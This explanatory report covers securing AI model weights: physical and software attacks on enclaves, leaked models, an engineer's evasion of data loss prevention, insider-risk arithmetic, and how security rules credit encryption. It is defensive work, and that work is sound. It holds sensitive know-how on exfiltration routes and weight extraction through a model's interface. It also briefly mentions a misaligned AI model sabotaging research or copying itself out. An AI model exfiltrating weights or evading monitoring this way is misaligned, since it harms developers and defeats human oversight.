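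All this suits a finished model better than one in development. A program that serves a model can stay the same for months, but researchers change training code constantly, and each change to code that handles the weights needs a new review and a new approved hash.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two research teams showed that someone with access to a server's circuit board could break the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves. Both used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Enclaves encrypt their contents before writing them to ordinary memory, so the teams also had to find ways around that encryption.

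Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first attack, Battering RAM. It used a device that cost less than €50 and worked on servers with DDR4 memory. According to KU Leuven, an attacker can carry out the attack without leaving a trace and needs only limited physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff in a data centre might have.

*TEE.fail*, disclosed in October, extended this kind of attack to DDR5 memory, and so to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. The attack works because the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can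 recognise repeated values and gradually infer secrets from them.

The researchers used this to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. This is more serious than reading one enclave's memory, because an attacker who has the attestation key *a* can sign an approved hash *h* together with a public key of their own choosing, and the KMS will encrypt the data key for them. The attacker can then decrypt the weights on a machine with no enclave. Chuang and colleagues also ran work on unprotected Nvidia accelerators while passing Nvidia's attestation, by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

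There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory when The Hacker News (2025) reported it. Intel and AMD don't plan to fix it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. AMD had already given the KU Leuven team the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Still, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates against a different attack that also needs physical access. Memory encryption is harder to change, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the encryption on current processors.

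Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether that is fair depends on where the server is. Chuang and colleagues note that chipmakers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the hardware, but that many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. A developer that runs its own guarded data centre can reasonably rely on an enclave against remote intruders and treat physical access as a separate problem. A developer that sends its weights to someone else's data centre still relies on that operator's honesty and physical security, whatever the attestation shows.

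The developer can reduce the danger from forged attestations by releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places, as in the systems Chuang and colleagues describe. A developer with its own data centres should already have a list of its processors. An attacker would then have to extract the attestation key from one of those machines, rather than from any suitable server bought second-hand.

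Enclaves have had software weaknesses too. In 2026, researchers published Fabricked, an attack on AMD enclaves that needs no device on the motherboard. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD can't call the attack out of scope on the same grounds, because it abuses the motherboard's start-up software, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted.

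### What accelerators protect in 2026

An enclave in the main processor doesn't by itself protect weights on the accelerators, where the model runs. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell accelerators have a confidential-computing mode that extends the protected area to them. The main processor's enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. Nvidia's release notes for one Blackwell card describe this arrangement with an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor. The host's operating system handles only ciphertext as the weights pass from the enclave to the accelerator.

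Thiergart and colleagues point out that the Blackwell accelerator relies on the main processor's enclave to isolate its memory and check its code, so someone who defeats that enclave may be able to reach the weights without attacking the accelerator. They want accelerators that can independently refuse the host access.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security review of Nvidia's system, concludes that the system protects bulk data but not always the context around it. For example, some messages between the driver software and the accelerator have encrypted contents but readable labels. Weights are bulk data, so this finding doesn't give attackers a way to steal them, although the exposed context can help attackers look for one. The review also notes that proprietary components still make outside analysis difficult.

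Nvidia announced its newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection between the rack's 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single protected area and advertises up to 98% of unprotected speed for the company's confidential-computing products, a best-case figure from the seller. The rack has roughly 20 TB of accelerator memory, so the 2 TB example model would fit inside it, and the weights wouldn't have to cross an unprotected connection between servers.

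The TEE.fail experiments covered only Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether the new rack, whose main processors are Nvidia's own, has the same weakness. Encrypting every connection also wouldn't make a badly written serving program safe, because the program would still receive the weights in plaintext.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Customers also ask developers to run models on the customers' own servers, where the developer controls neither the building nor the operating system. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a proposed standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a list of conditions for the customer's machine, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them.

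*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The machine asks a key broker for a random, single-use challenge, which stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. It then returns an attestation that includes the challenge, the hash of the running software and a temporary key. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key for that machine alone. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

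OPAQUE says that it has run this on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers. Its public demonstration shows much less, because both sides of the exchange run in one ordinary program with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 tests released with it also use artificial certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks. Passing these tests shows that the software follows the proposed rules, but a developer would still have to test the hardware it planned to use.

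Withdrawing access to the key only blocks later requests for it. If a machine is still running the model, the software inside the enclave has to stop running it and erase the weights.

Pogorelec notes a more basic problem, which OPAQUE acknowledges. The broker can't tell a genuine attestation from one signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys, and a customer who owns the server has the time and physical access to attempt it. The proposal could stop a customer's employee from copying the weights with ordinary administrative tools, but it isn't reliable protection against a customer determined to steal the model.

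## Insiders and authorised recipients, and the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The Weight Custody Manifest is meant to let customers run a model without being able to copy it. Meta and the French company Mistral gave outsiders usable copies of models with far less protection, and those models leaked in 2023 and 2024. Encryption in storage and on the network can protect such a delivery, but it no longer helps once the recipient has the readable files.

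### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Unlike the makers of similar products, Meta let researchers download the model, according to a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to the company. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies soon spread through torrents, which have no central server to shut down because downloaders share pieces of the file with each other. Boughedda reported for Investing.com that Meta's spokesperson did not deny the leak and said the company aimed to share models with researchers.

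The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection can transfer that in about three hours. With its parameters rounded to four bits each, the model fits on a cheap memory stick.

Meta emailed approved applicants a signed download link, similar to the one Microsoft's researchers exposed. TLS would have protected the download from eavesdroppers, and any encryption on Meta's drives would have protected the files from someone who stole a drive. Applicants still ended up with plaintext, as Meta intended, so stronger encryption at Meta's end would not have limited what they could then upload.

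A recipient can also forward the download link instead of the files. The programmer shawwn (2023), who was thought to have used the 4chan copy of LLaMA, recalls in *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge* downloading the model from Facebook itself.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta had included to trace leaks. If that is right, Meta could have identified the leaker but couldn't recall the copies. Tracing works mainly as a deterrent, and it has to deter every recipient. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 100 recipients and 95% with 300.

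### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that it was an old Mistral model and blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to build the model so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly.

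RAND says a leading model has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice, citing press reports on the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. Miqu is presumably the arguable case, given the model's age.

The Mistral case involved an insider at another company, whose staff Mistral did not hire and probably couldn't monitor. As with LLaMA, the recipient needed readable weights to run the model on its own machines. Mistral could have kept the weights on its own servers and let the customer send requests there. An enclave on the customer's servers might also have prevented an ordinary employee from getting the files.

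Mensch said that the leaked copy was quantised (its weights had been rounded to save space) and watermarked. To be useful, a watermark has to survive changes like this rounding. Rounding to four bits would erase a mark hidden in the least significant digits of the weights. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where the marks differ.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about AI hardware and software rather than weights. But court documents in his case describe in detail how an employee with legitimate access got confidential files out of a company that was monitoring its network.

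Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of February 2025, his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported. The indictment does not say whether he could read any weight files.

Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied the contents of each file into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those from Google's network. Prosecutors alleged that this method evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which monitored and logged certain transfers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

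Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found logs of the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which he had made 19 months earlier.

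Encryption could not have helped much. Ding had to read these documents to do his job, so Google's systems decrypted them for him. Google was probably encrypting the stolen copies too, since his personal account was also on Google Cloud.

Weights would be much harder to steal the way Ding stole documents. Prosecutors showed at trial that he took more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 MB of text. The trillion-parameter model is more than 300,000 times larger, far too large to paste into Apple Notes. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorise.

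An insider could make up for some of this difference by copying the model slowly. Ding's main series of uploads lasted 346 days. Uploading the 2 TB model over the same period would mean sending 5.8 GB a day, or 1.4 GB a day for the four-bit version. Many employees send that much in video calls and shared files. A monitoring system that looks only for unusually large transfers could miss it, so a developer also needs to track how much data each person has sent over months.

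In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

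Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up and four other Chinese companies.

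### What different insiders can get

Ding and the recipients of LLaMA could read what they stole or leaked, but many people who work around a model can't read its weights. The table assumes that the developer uses client-side encryption, keeps the keys in a separate KMS and runs the model on compute hosts without confidential computing. It also assumes that each person has only the access listed.

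| Insider | Access | What they can get alone | What they can get with one accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Drives, cables and servers | Ciphertext, unless they attack a running server or tap an unencrypted cable | Plaintext, with a KMS administrator |
| Storage administrator | Stored files | Ciphertext | Plaintext, with a KMS administrator |
| Backup operator | Copies of stored files | Ciphertext, unless a backup also contains a usable key | Plaintext, with a KMS administrator |
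| KMS administrator | Keys and the policy on who may use them | A decryption right, but nothing to decrypt | Plaintext, with any of the three people above |
| Researcher with read access | Stored files and a decryption right | Plaintext of the models they may read | Models that only the accomplice may read |
| Engineer who can deploy code to hosts | The programs that run beside the weights | Plaintext of the models on those hosts | Models on the accomplice's hosts |
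| Holder of emergency access | Whatever the emergency account can override, often everything | Plaintext | No accomplice needed |

A storage administrator and a backup operator gain nothing by working together, because both have access only to ciphertext. Anyone in the first four rows could get plaintext by recruiting someone from the last three, but the recruit could have stolen the weights alone.

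A review of key permissions can easily overlook the engineer. They may not have permission to decrypt the weights, but they choose what runs on the compute host, which has that permission. A few extra lines in a loading program could copy the weights to another file after the host decrypts them.

Some of these entries would change under different designs. With server-side encryption, a storage administrator who controls the running storage software could capture plaintext. With confidential computing, the engineer would need to get the altered program's hash approved, either by recruiting whoever approves it or by hiding the change well enough to pass review.

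### Can encryption stop insiders?

Encryption can stop insiders who lack either the key or the ciphertext. The technician, the storage administrator and the backup operator have the ciphertext but no key, and the KMS administrator has the keys but not the ciphertext. Encryption can't stop privileged insiders, such as the researcher, the engineer and the holder of emergency access, because their legitimate access includes a decryption right or control over a compute host.

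How much encryption helps against insiders depends on how many people hold each role. Suppose a developer has 30 technicians, eight storage administrators, four backup operators and three KMS administrators, plus 20 researchers with read access, ten engineers who deploy code and two holders of emergency access. If the stored weights were in plaintext, 74 people (everyone except the KMS administrators) might be able to steal them alone, though a technician might have to take many drives. With encryption, the number falls to 32, made up of the researchers, the engineers and the holders of emergency access.

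Give each person an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the model. The chance that at least one person is both willing and able to do it alone is then

$$1 - 0.999^{74} \approx 7.1\%$$

without encryption, and 1 − 0.999<sup>32</sup>, or about 3.2%, with it. The 42 people with only ciphertext could still succeed with a KMS administrator's help, but the chance of having a willing person on both sides is only about one in 8,000, and the two would have to find each other.

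The last figure is too optimistic, because the two people's decisions may not be independent. An intelligence service could recruit both. A thief could also steal the second person's login, as the LastPass intruder did, or get help from someone who doesn't know what the help is for. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on three days so that he appeared to be at work. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this, and the indictment doesn't allege that the colleague knew about the stolen files. A storage administrator could similarly ask a friend on the KMS team for temporary permission "to fix a broken backup".

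Most of the remaining risk comes from the 32 people who can get plaintext alone. Separation of duties, which means dividing powers so that no one person can carry out a theft, can reduce that number. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted read access. If 15 of the 20 researchers could work through an interface that runs experiments without returning the weights, and no engineer could deploy code without a colleague's approval, only seven people could take the weights alone. At the same one-in-a-thousand rate, the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do so would be 0.7%.

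These seven still matter, and the numbers are invented, but the example shows that encryption and separation of duties depend on each other. Encrypting the files achieves little if everyone can decrypt them, and a researcher who loses the right to decrypt may still be able to read files stored in plaintext.

### Small teams and emergency access

A start-up with six engineers can't easily assign storage, keys and deployment to different people. The person who set up the KMS probably also runs the storage account and fixes the servers. The company may define three separate roles, but anyone who can log in to all of them has their combined access.

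Larger companies have a similar problem during emergencies. If someone makes a mistake in the KMS policy, no host can load the model after a restart, and the people who normally correct the policy may be locked out too. Developers therefore often keep an emergency ("break-glass") account that can override the usual restrictions. Anyone who can use this account without a second person's approval can do everything that separation of duties was supposed to prevent, which also gives intruders a reason to look for its password.

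Logging the account's use and raising an alarm can help catch misuse, but on a fast connection the weights could be copied out before anyone reads the alert.

### Two-person approval

The usual safeguard is to require two people for the most dangerous actions, so that someone who holds every role still can't complete them alone. The KMS can block a policy change until a second administrator approves it, and the deployment system can reject code that only its author has reviewed. A six-person team can do this without hiring anyone, because the second person can be a colleague who understands the request.

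Emergency access can work in the same way. Suppose the developer runs its own KMS and wants a backup of the master key *m* that any two of five people can recover. Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, does this with a straight line. The developer treats *m* as a number, picks a prime *p* larger than *m* and a random number *a* from 0 to *p* − 1, and gives person *i* the share

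$$s_i = m + ai \pmod p$$

Two points determine a line, so persons *i* and *j* can combine their shares to get

$$m = \frac{j s_i - i s_j}{j - i} \pmod p$$

For example, take *p* = 101, *m* = 42 and *a* = 17. Person 1 gets 59 and person 2 gets 76, and together they compute 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. Person 1 alone learns nothing about *m*, because for every possible *m* from 0 to 100, some value of *a* gives a share of 59. A real system would use a prime of more than 256 bits.

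Having five share-holders also makes it easier to respond at night. If each person independently has a 90% chance of answering the phone, a team of two can reach both only 81% of the time. The chance of reaching at least two people is 97% with three share-holders and 99.95% with five. A very small team may decide that it can't accept the delay of reaching a second person. It then relies on the honesty and account security of each person who can act alone.

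The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes both forms of the rule. Two people must authorise critical operations involving the most sensitive models, and a two-person rule also applies to unescorted access to areas that hold protected information. The draft sorts staff into five levels by how sensitive their access is, with stricter background checks and monitoring at each higher level. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. They also treat a misaligned AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat.

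Two-person approval can fail without collusion. An engineer who receives 20 requests a day will start approving them without reading them, and a junior employee may not want to question a manager. Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge because Ding had asked. Approvers are more likely to refuse a bad request if they receive few requests and each requester states exactly what they want to do.

The approval also has to cover what happens after decryption. If two people agree to release the data key or a rebuilt master key to one engineer's laptop, that engineer can keep it indefinitely. It is safer for the two people to approve a particular job, such as loading a named model onto a named host with code both have reviewed, so that neither of them receives the key or the weights.

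## How payment-card, privacy and government rules credit encryption

Auditors and regulators often check whether a company encrypts its sensitive data, partly because that is easier to check than whether an intruder could read the data. Most of their rules cover card numbers, medical records or government files rather than model weights. An AI developer may still have to follow several of these rules, and anyone writing rules for weights is likely to borrow from them.

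### Card numbers and disk encryption

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the main card brands founded. The standard requires them to make card numbers unreadable wherever they store them, including in backups and logs. They can encrypt the numbers, remove some of the digits, or replace the numbers with hashes or tokens.

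Under Requirement 3.5.1.2, a company can rely solely on encrypting a whole disk or partition only for "removable electronic media", such as a memory stick. On anything else, the company must also make the card numbers unreadable in another way, for example by encrypting individual files or database fields. Drives and backup tapes in a data centre count as non-removable, even if staff can swap the drives while the server is running.

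The Council's reason is that disk encryption usually protects everything under one key and decrypts it automatically when the system runs. It helps "in the event of physical loss of a disk", but an intruder on the running system gets plaintext. An earlier version of the rule accepted disk encryption if its login was separate from the operating system's, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS Requirement 3.4.1?* A separate password helps only until someone enters it, which unlocks the disk for whoever controls the machine.

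Companies had three years to prepare for the stricter rule, which appeared in version 4.0 of the standard in March 2022 as a recommended practice and became mandatory on 31 March 2025. The 2024 revision did not add or remove any requirements.

If the same rule covered weights, a developer would get no credit for disk encryption on a compute host that keeps a complete copy of the model on its local drive. It is less clear how the rule would treat server-side encryption in a storage service. The restriction covers methods that supply plaintext automatically, without an authorised user asking for it. Amazon's S3 would probably pass because it decrypts a file only on request, although a thief with a stolen login can make the same request. But the Council's guidance warns against relying on disk encryption in any system with "transparent decryption upon user authentication", which describes S3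 fairly well.

The rule would do little for weights in memory. Its stated aim is for companies to decrypt card numbers only when they have a legitimate business need. A shop processing a refund needs one card number, so millions of others can stay encrypted. A model needs all its weights for as long as it runs, so a developer could meet this aim while leaving them all in plaintext.

The standard also requires less encryption on networks than on disks. Companies must encrypt card numbers on "open, public networks", but encrypting them on internal networks is only good practice. Google's private fibre in 2013 would probably have counted as internal, and so would the cables that carry unencrypted traffic between servers in a training cluster.

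Encrypting card data does not by itself take it out of scope of the payment-card standard, PCI DSS, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026). A company that encrypts its card numbers still has to restrict access to them and secure the machines that handle them.

### Exemptions from breach notification

Privacy laws give companies a different reason to encrypt. Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk, unless it had made the data "unintelligible to any person who is not authorised to access it". The article gives encryption as an example. A separate article requires the company to report the breach to its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

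The US rules for health data under the HIPAA law work similarly. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors have to report breaches of "unsecured" information, meaning information that an approved method hasn't made "unusable, unreadable, or indecipherable to unauthorized persons". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) approves encryption only if the key hasn't been breached too, and advises keeping keys in a different place from the data. If the information was secured, the organisation doesn't have to notify the patients or the department.

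Both sets of rules would normally excuse a company from reporting the loss of an encrypted drive if it hadn't also lost the key. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, a burglar takes two tablets from a children's day-care centre. The centre doesn't need to notify anyone, because the tablets are encrypted, switched off and protected by a strong password, and it has a backup. Morgan Stanley might have avoided writing to about 15 million customers if it had encrypted its drives this well.

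The result is the opposite when an intruder's access includes decryption. A storage service may accept a stolen login and decrypt the data, but the law still treats the person using it as unauthorised. HHS's 2016 ransomware guidance illustrates this with two laptops that have full-disk encryption. If a thief takes one while it is switched off, the information on it is secured. If malware infects the other while an employee is using it, the malware gets the files already decrypted, and HHS presumes a breach. An intruder on a compute host is in the same position as the malware.

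One stolen file can contain both encrypted and readable data. In the LastPass theft, encryption couldn't justify an exemption from notification for the names and addresses, because the thief could read them. For the encrypted vaults, a regulator would have to consider whether a thief could guess the master passwords. The European board also tells companies to reconsider a decision not to notify if the key later leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption. If someone recorded a developer's encrypted traffic, the developer could have to reconsider notification years later.

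Neither law protects weights as such. GDPR could still apply to a stolen model that had memorised personal data, and the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The part of these laws that applies best to weights is the test of whether the person who took the data can read it. But companies apply that test only after a theft, and telling people about stolen weights doesn't help much.

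### What an SC-28 assessment can show

US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls published by NIST. Cloud companies that sell to agencies usually have to meet requirements drawn from it too. Control SC-8 covers data sent over networks, and SC-28 covers stored data.

SC-8 requires an organisation to protect the confidentiality or integrity of transmitted information, or both. It is broader than the card industry's requirement because it covers internal and external networks, but it lets the organisation use guarded cables instead of encryption. SC-8(1) adds a requirement for cryptography. Other additions go beyond what most companies do. SC-8(4) hides the timing and volume of traffic, which would stop an eavesdropper from recognising a 2 TB transfer. SC-8(2) protects information while a machine is preparing to send it or receiving it, but doesn't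 cover the weights once they have been loaded.

SC-28 doesn't cover weights in use, because it applies to information at rest, which CSF Tools' copy of the control, *SC-28*, defines as information "not in process or in transit". SC-28(1) requires cryptography, and NIST includes it in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not low-impact ones. Keeping keys in protected hardware is a separate option that isn't in any of the standard sets.

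SC-28(1) lets the organisation specify which information it will encrypt and on which devices or media. STIGViewer's *Cryptographic Protection* explains that the organisation can encrypt either a whole device or individual files. Disk encryption in a data centre can therefore satisfy this control, although the card industry no longer accepts it as sufficient.

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model lists "production checkpoints" in the first blank and its main storage service in the second. Assessors can examine documents, interview staff and test systems, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*. If the developer passes, they can conclude that it was encrypting its production checkpoints in that service when they checked. The result doesn't cover the four-bit copy a researcher had saved elsewhere, because nobody listed it. It also doesn't show how many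 people have decryption rights, which access controls elsewhere in the catalogue address.

A broader principle in the catalogue, continuous protection (SA-8(19)), could cover weights in memory. NIST warns there against any period in which data is unprotected, whether in storage, communication or processing. But the protection doesn't have to be encryption, and the principle mainly concerns data used to enforce the security policy, such as keys. Under SA-8(12), programs don't need to protect themselves from an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, if the design treats the kernel as the most trustworthy component. An organisation could follow both principles by running the model on an ordinary server and trusting its operating system, but an intruder who took over the operating system would then have the weights.

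### NIST's unfinished AI overlays

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a particular use and explain how to apply them. They don't yet add any specific protection for weights in use.

The only overlay text published so far is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026), with uses such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. It includes draft guidance for 11 controls. The guidance on least privilege suggests restricting each service account to specific model files and computing resources, which would limit what an intruder could fetch from a compromised host. The guidance on preventing exfiltration mostly addresses attackers who extract information by using the model. The outline lists SC-28, continuous protection and process isolation only as candidates, without guidance.

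Process isolation, or SC-39, keeps each running program's memory separate from the others'. But the operating system normally enforces that separation, so an intruder who controls the operating system can get around it. NIST would have to ask for something closer to confidential computing to protect the decrypted weights from that intruder.

A later overlay for AI developers would be a more natural place for such a requirement. NIST has suggested mapping its controls to the model files that matter most for security, and it lists model weights among the components the project is meant to cover. In January, NIST planned to release drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, but the page still had only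 the January outline. The update renamed the project because an executive order in September had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### The EU Code's rules for weights in use

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to covering a model's whole path from storage to accelerator. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

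Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They should encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a trusted platform module, the kind of chip that unlocks a server's disk at start-up. The weights should be decrypted only for legitimate use, and only into "non-persistent memory". For weights in use, developers should adopt confidential computing with attestation "as appropriate". The Code also suggests limiting how much data can leave through interfaces with access to the weights.

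Several of these measures address gaps that encryption at rest leaves. The register would help a developer find the researcher's four-bit copy, which an SC-28 assessment could miss. The rule about non-persistent memory would stop a host from caching plaintext weights on its local drive, but it doesn't limit how long they stay in memory. Keeping keys in the server's own module may not help if a thief takes the whole server.

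The words "as appropriate" give developers wide discretion over confidential computing. Developers can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Some flexibility makes sense, because attestation is awkward for training code that changes often. But a developer might decide that confidential computing isn't appropriate for its whole fleet, and an outsider would need detailed knowledge of that fleet to challenge the decision.

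The Code requires each developer to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. A regulator can then check the encryption against that statement. If a developer names outside hackers as a threat, it has to explain what happens when one of them takes over a compute host, where encrypted drives don't protect weights already decrypted in memory. The security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

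### What RAND's guide means by model theft

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide that matches security measures to the threats they reduce, lists encrypting weights at rest and in transit as a measure against "model theft" and "model stealing attack". Both labels come from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. RAND's explanation covers only unauthorised access or extraction "during storage or transmission", which is narrower than the labels could suggest.

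Encryption protects weights on a lost drive, a tapped cable or a stolen backup, provided the thief doesn't also get a key. It doesn't stop an intruder who reads a compute host's memory, or an employee who uses a legitimate right to decrypt the weights. RAND has separate measures for these threats, such as restricting access by role and isolating the systems that process weights. Its full list of controls for weights doesn't include confidential computing.

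Someone can also copy a model through its public interface without stealing any files, usually by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. OWASP's description of model theft includes this, but encrypting the weights has no effect on it, because the developer's own servers decrypt the weights to answer a paying customer. The imitation has different weights and may be worse than the original.

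In some cases an interface has given away actual weights. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector *h*, with *n* entries, by a matrix of weights *U* to give a score for every possible next token. If an attacker collects the scores for more than *n* different prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix *Z*, then

$$Z = UH$$

where the columns of *H* are the internal vectors. The attacker sees only *Z*, but can work out *n* from it and recover *U*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20. In a trillion-parameter model with 200,000 tokens and an *n* of 16,000, this layer would hold 3.2 billion parameters, or about 0.3% of the total. The developer can block the attack by returning less detailed scores, but not by encrypting its files.

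RAND correctly leaves its third label, "model extraction", off the entry for encryption at rest and in transit, because the term usually refers to copying a model by querying it, which this encryption doesn't prevent. But RAND applies the label to using cryptography when weights are generated and stored, which wouldn't prevent querying either. It also lists regular backups as a measure against both theft and extraction. Backups help a developer recover from losing its weights, but each one is another copy that could be stolen, as happened at LastPass. The labels are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much protection a measure gives.

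Other guidance for AI systems has similar gaps. *Encryption of AI Data at Rest*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends encryption to protect valuable models from theft and accepts full-disk encryption as one way to do it. For data held in memory, it advises loading the data from encrypted storage, protecting it in transit and encrypting anything saved to disk. A bank could follow all of this advice and still lose a model to an intruder on the server that runs it, because the weights are decrypted in memory there.

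### Complying while leaving hosts exposed

The card industry's rule is the most useful starting point for storage because it specifies which threat disk encryption addresses and gives it no credit against others. The notification laws rightly consider whether the thief can read the data, including whether the thief has the key. SC-8 and SC-28 make encryption a routine requirement that assessors can check before an incident. RAND's guide places encryption alongside measures for access and isolation, and the EU Code goes further and calls for protection while the weights are in use.

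A developer could still meet nearly all of these requirements without protecting its compute hosts from an intruder. Suppose it encrypts every drive, separately encrypts each checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model under a 256-bit key, and uses TLS on every connection. It lists all its copies for the SC-28 assessors, keeps the keys in approved hardware, and decrypts weights only into memory. It then records that confidential computing isn't yet appropriate because its serving software changes too often.

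The developer would pass a storage review modeled on the payment-card rules and an assessment of NIST controls SC-8(1) and SC-28(1), and it could meet RAND's entry for encryption at rest and in transit. It would have a reasonable case under the EU Code if the regulator accepted its explanation. If it lost a drive holding customers' conversations, it probably wouldn't have to notify them. But an intruder who took over one of the servers running the model could still copy the weights.

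## How much encryption should count in weight-security levels

Unlike most encryption rules, RAND's five security levels are defined by the attackers they should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a developer needs at each level, including all those from the levels below. Almost all the measures on ordinary encryption of weights appear at SL1 and SL2. The measures added from SL3 upwards mostly restrict who and what can reach the decrypted weights.

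### From SL1 to SL3

SL1 covers hobbyists and attackers who use the same method against every target. At this level, the developer encrypts its weights with keys of at least 128 bits, both in storage and in transit over untrusted networks such as the internet. RAND labels this "best effort". The level relies on employees to keep sensitive files on the company's own devices and cloud accounts.

SL2 is meant to defend against professional hackers who attack opportunistically. It raises the key length from 128 to 256 bits, but this adds little protection in practice, because nobody can search through 2<sup>128</sup> keys. The requirements for handling keys and copies matter more. The developer must keep every key in a KMS, require authentication to use it, and never send plaintext weights over a public or unencrypted channel. It may store weights only on servers, not on laptops, and must either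 prevent stray copies or regularly search for them. A search could find the four-bit copy that a researcher saved in the wrong place.

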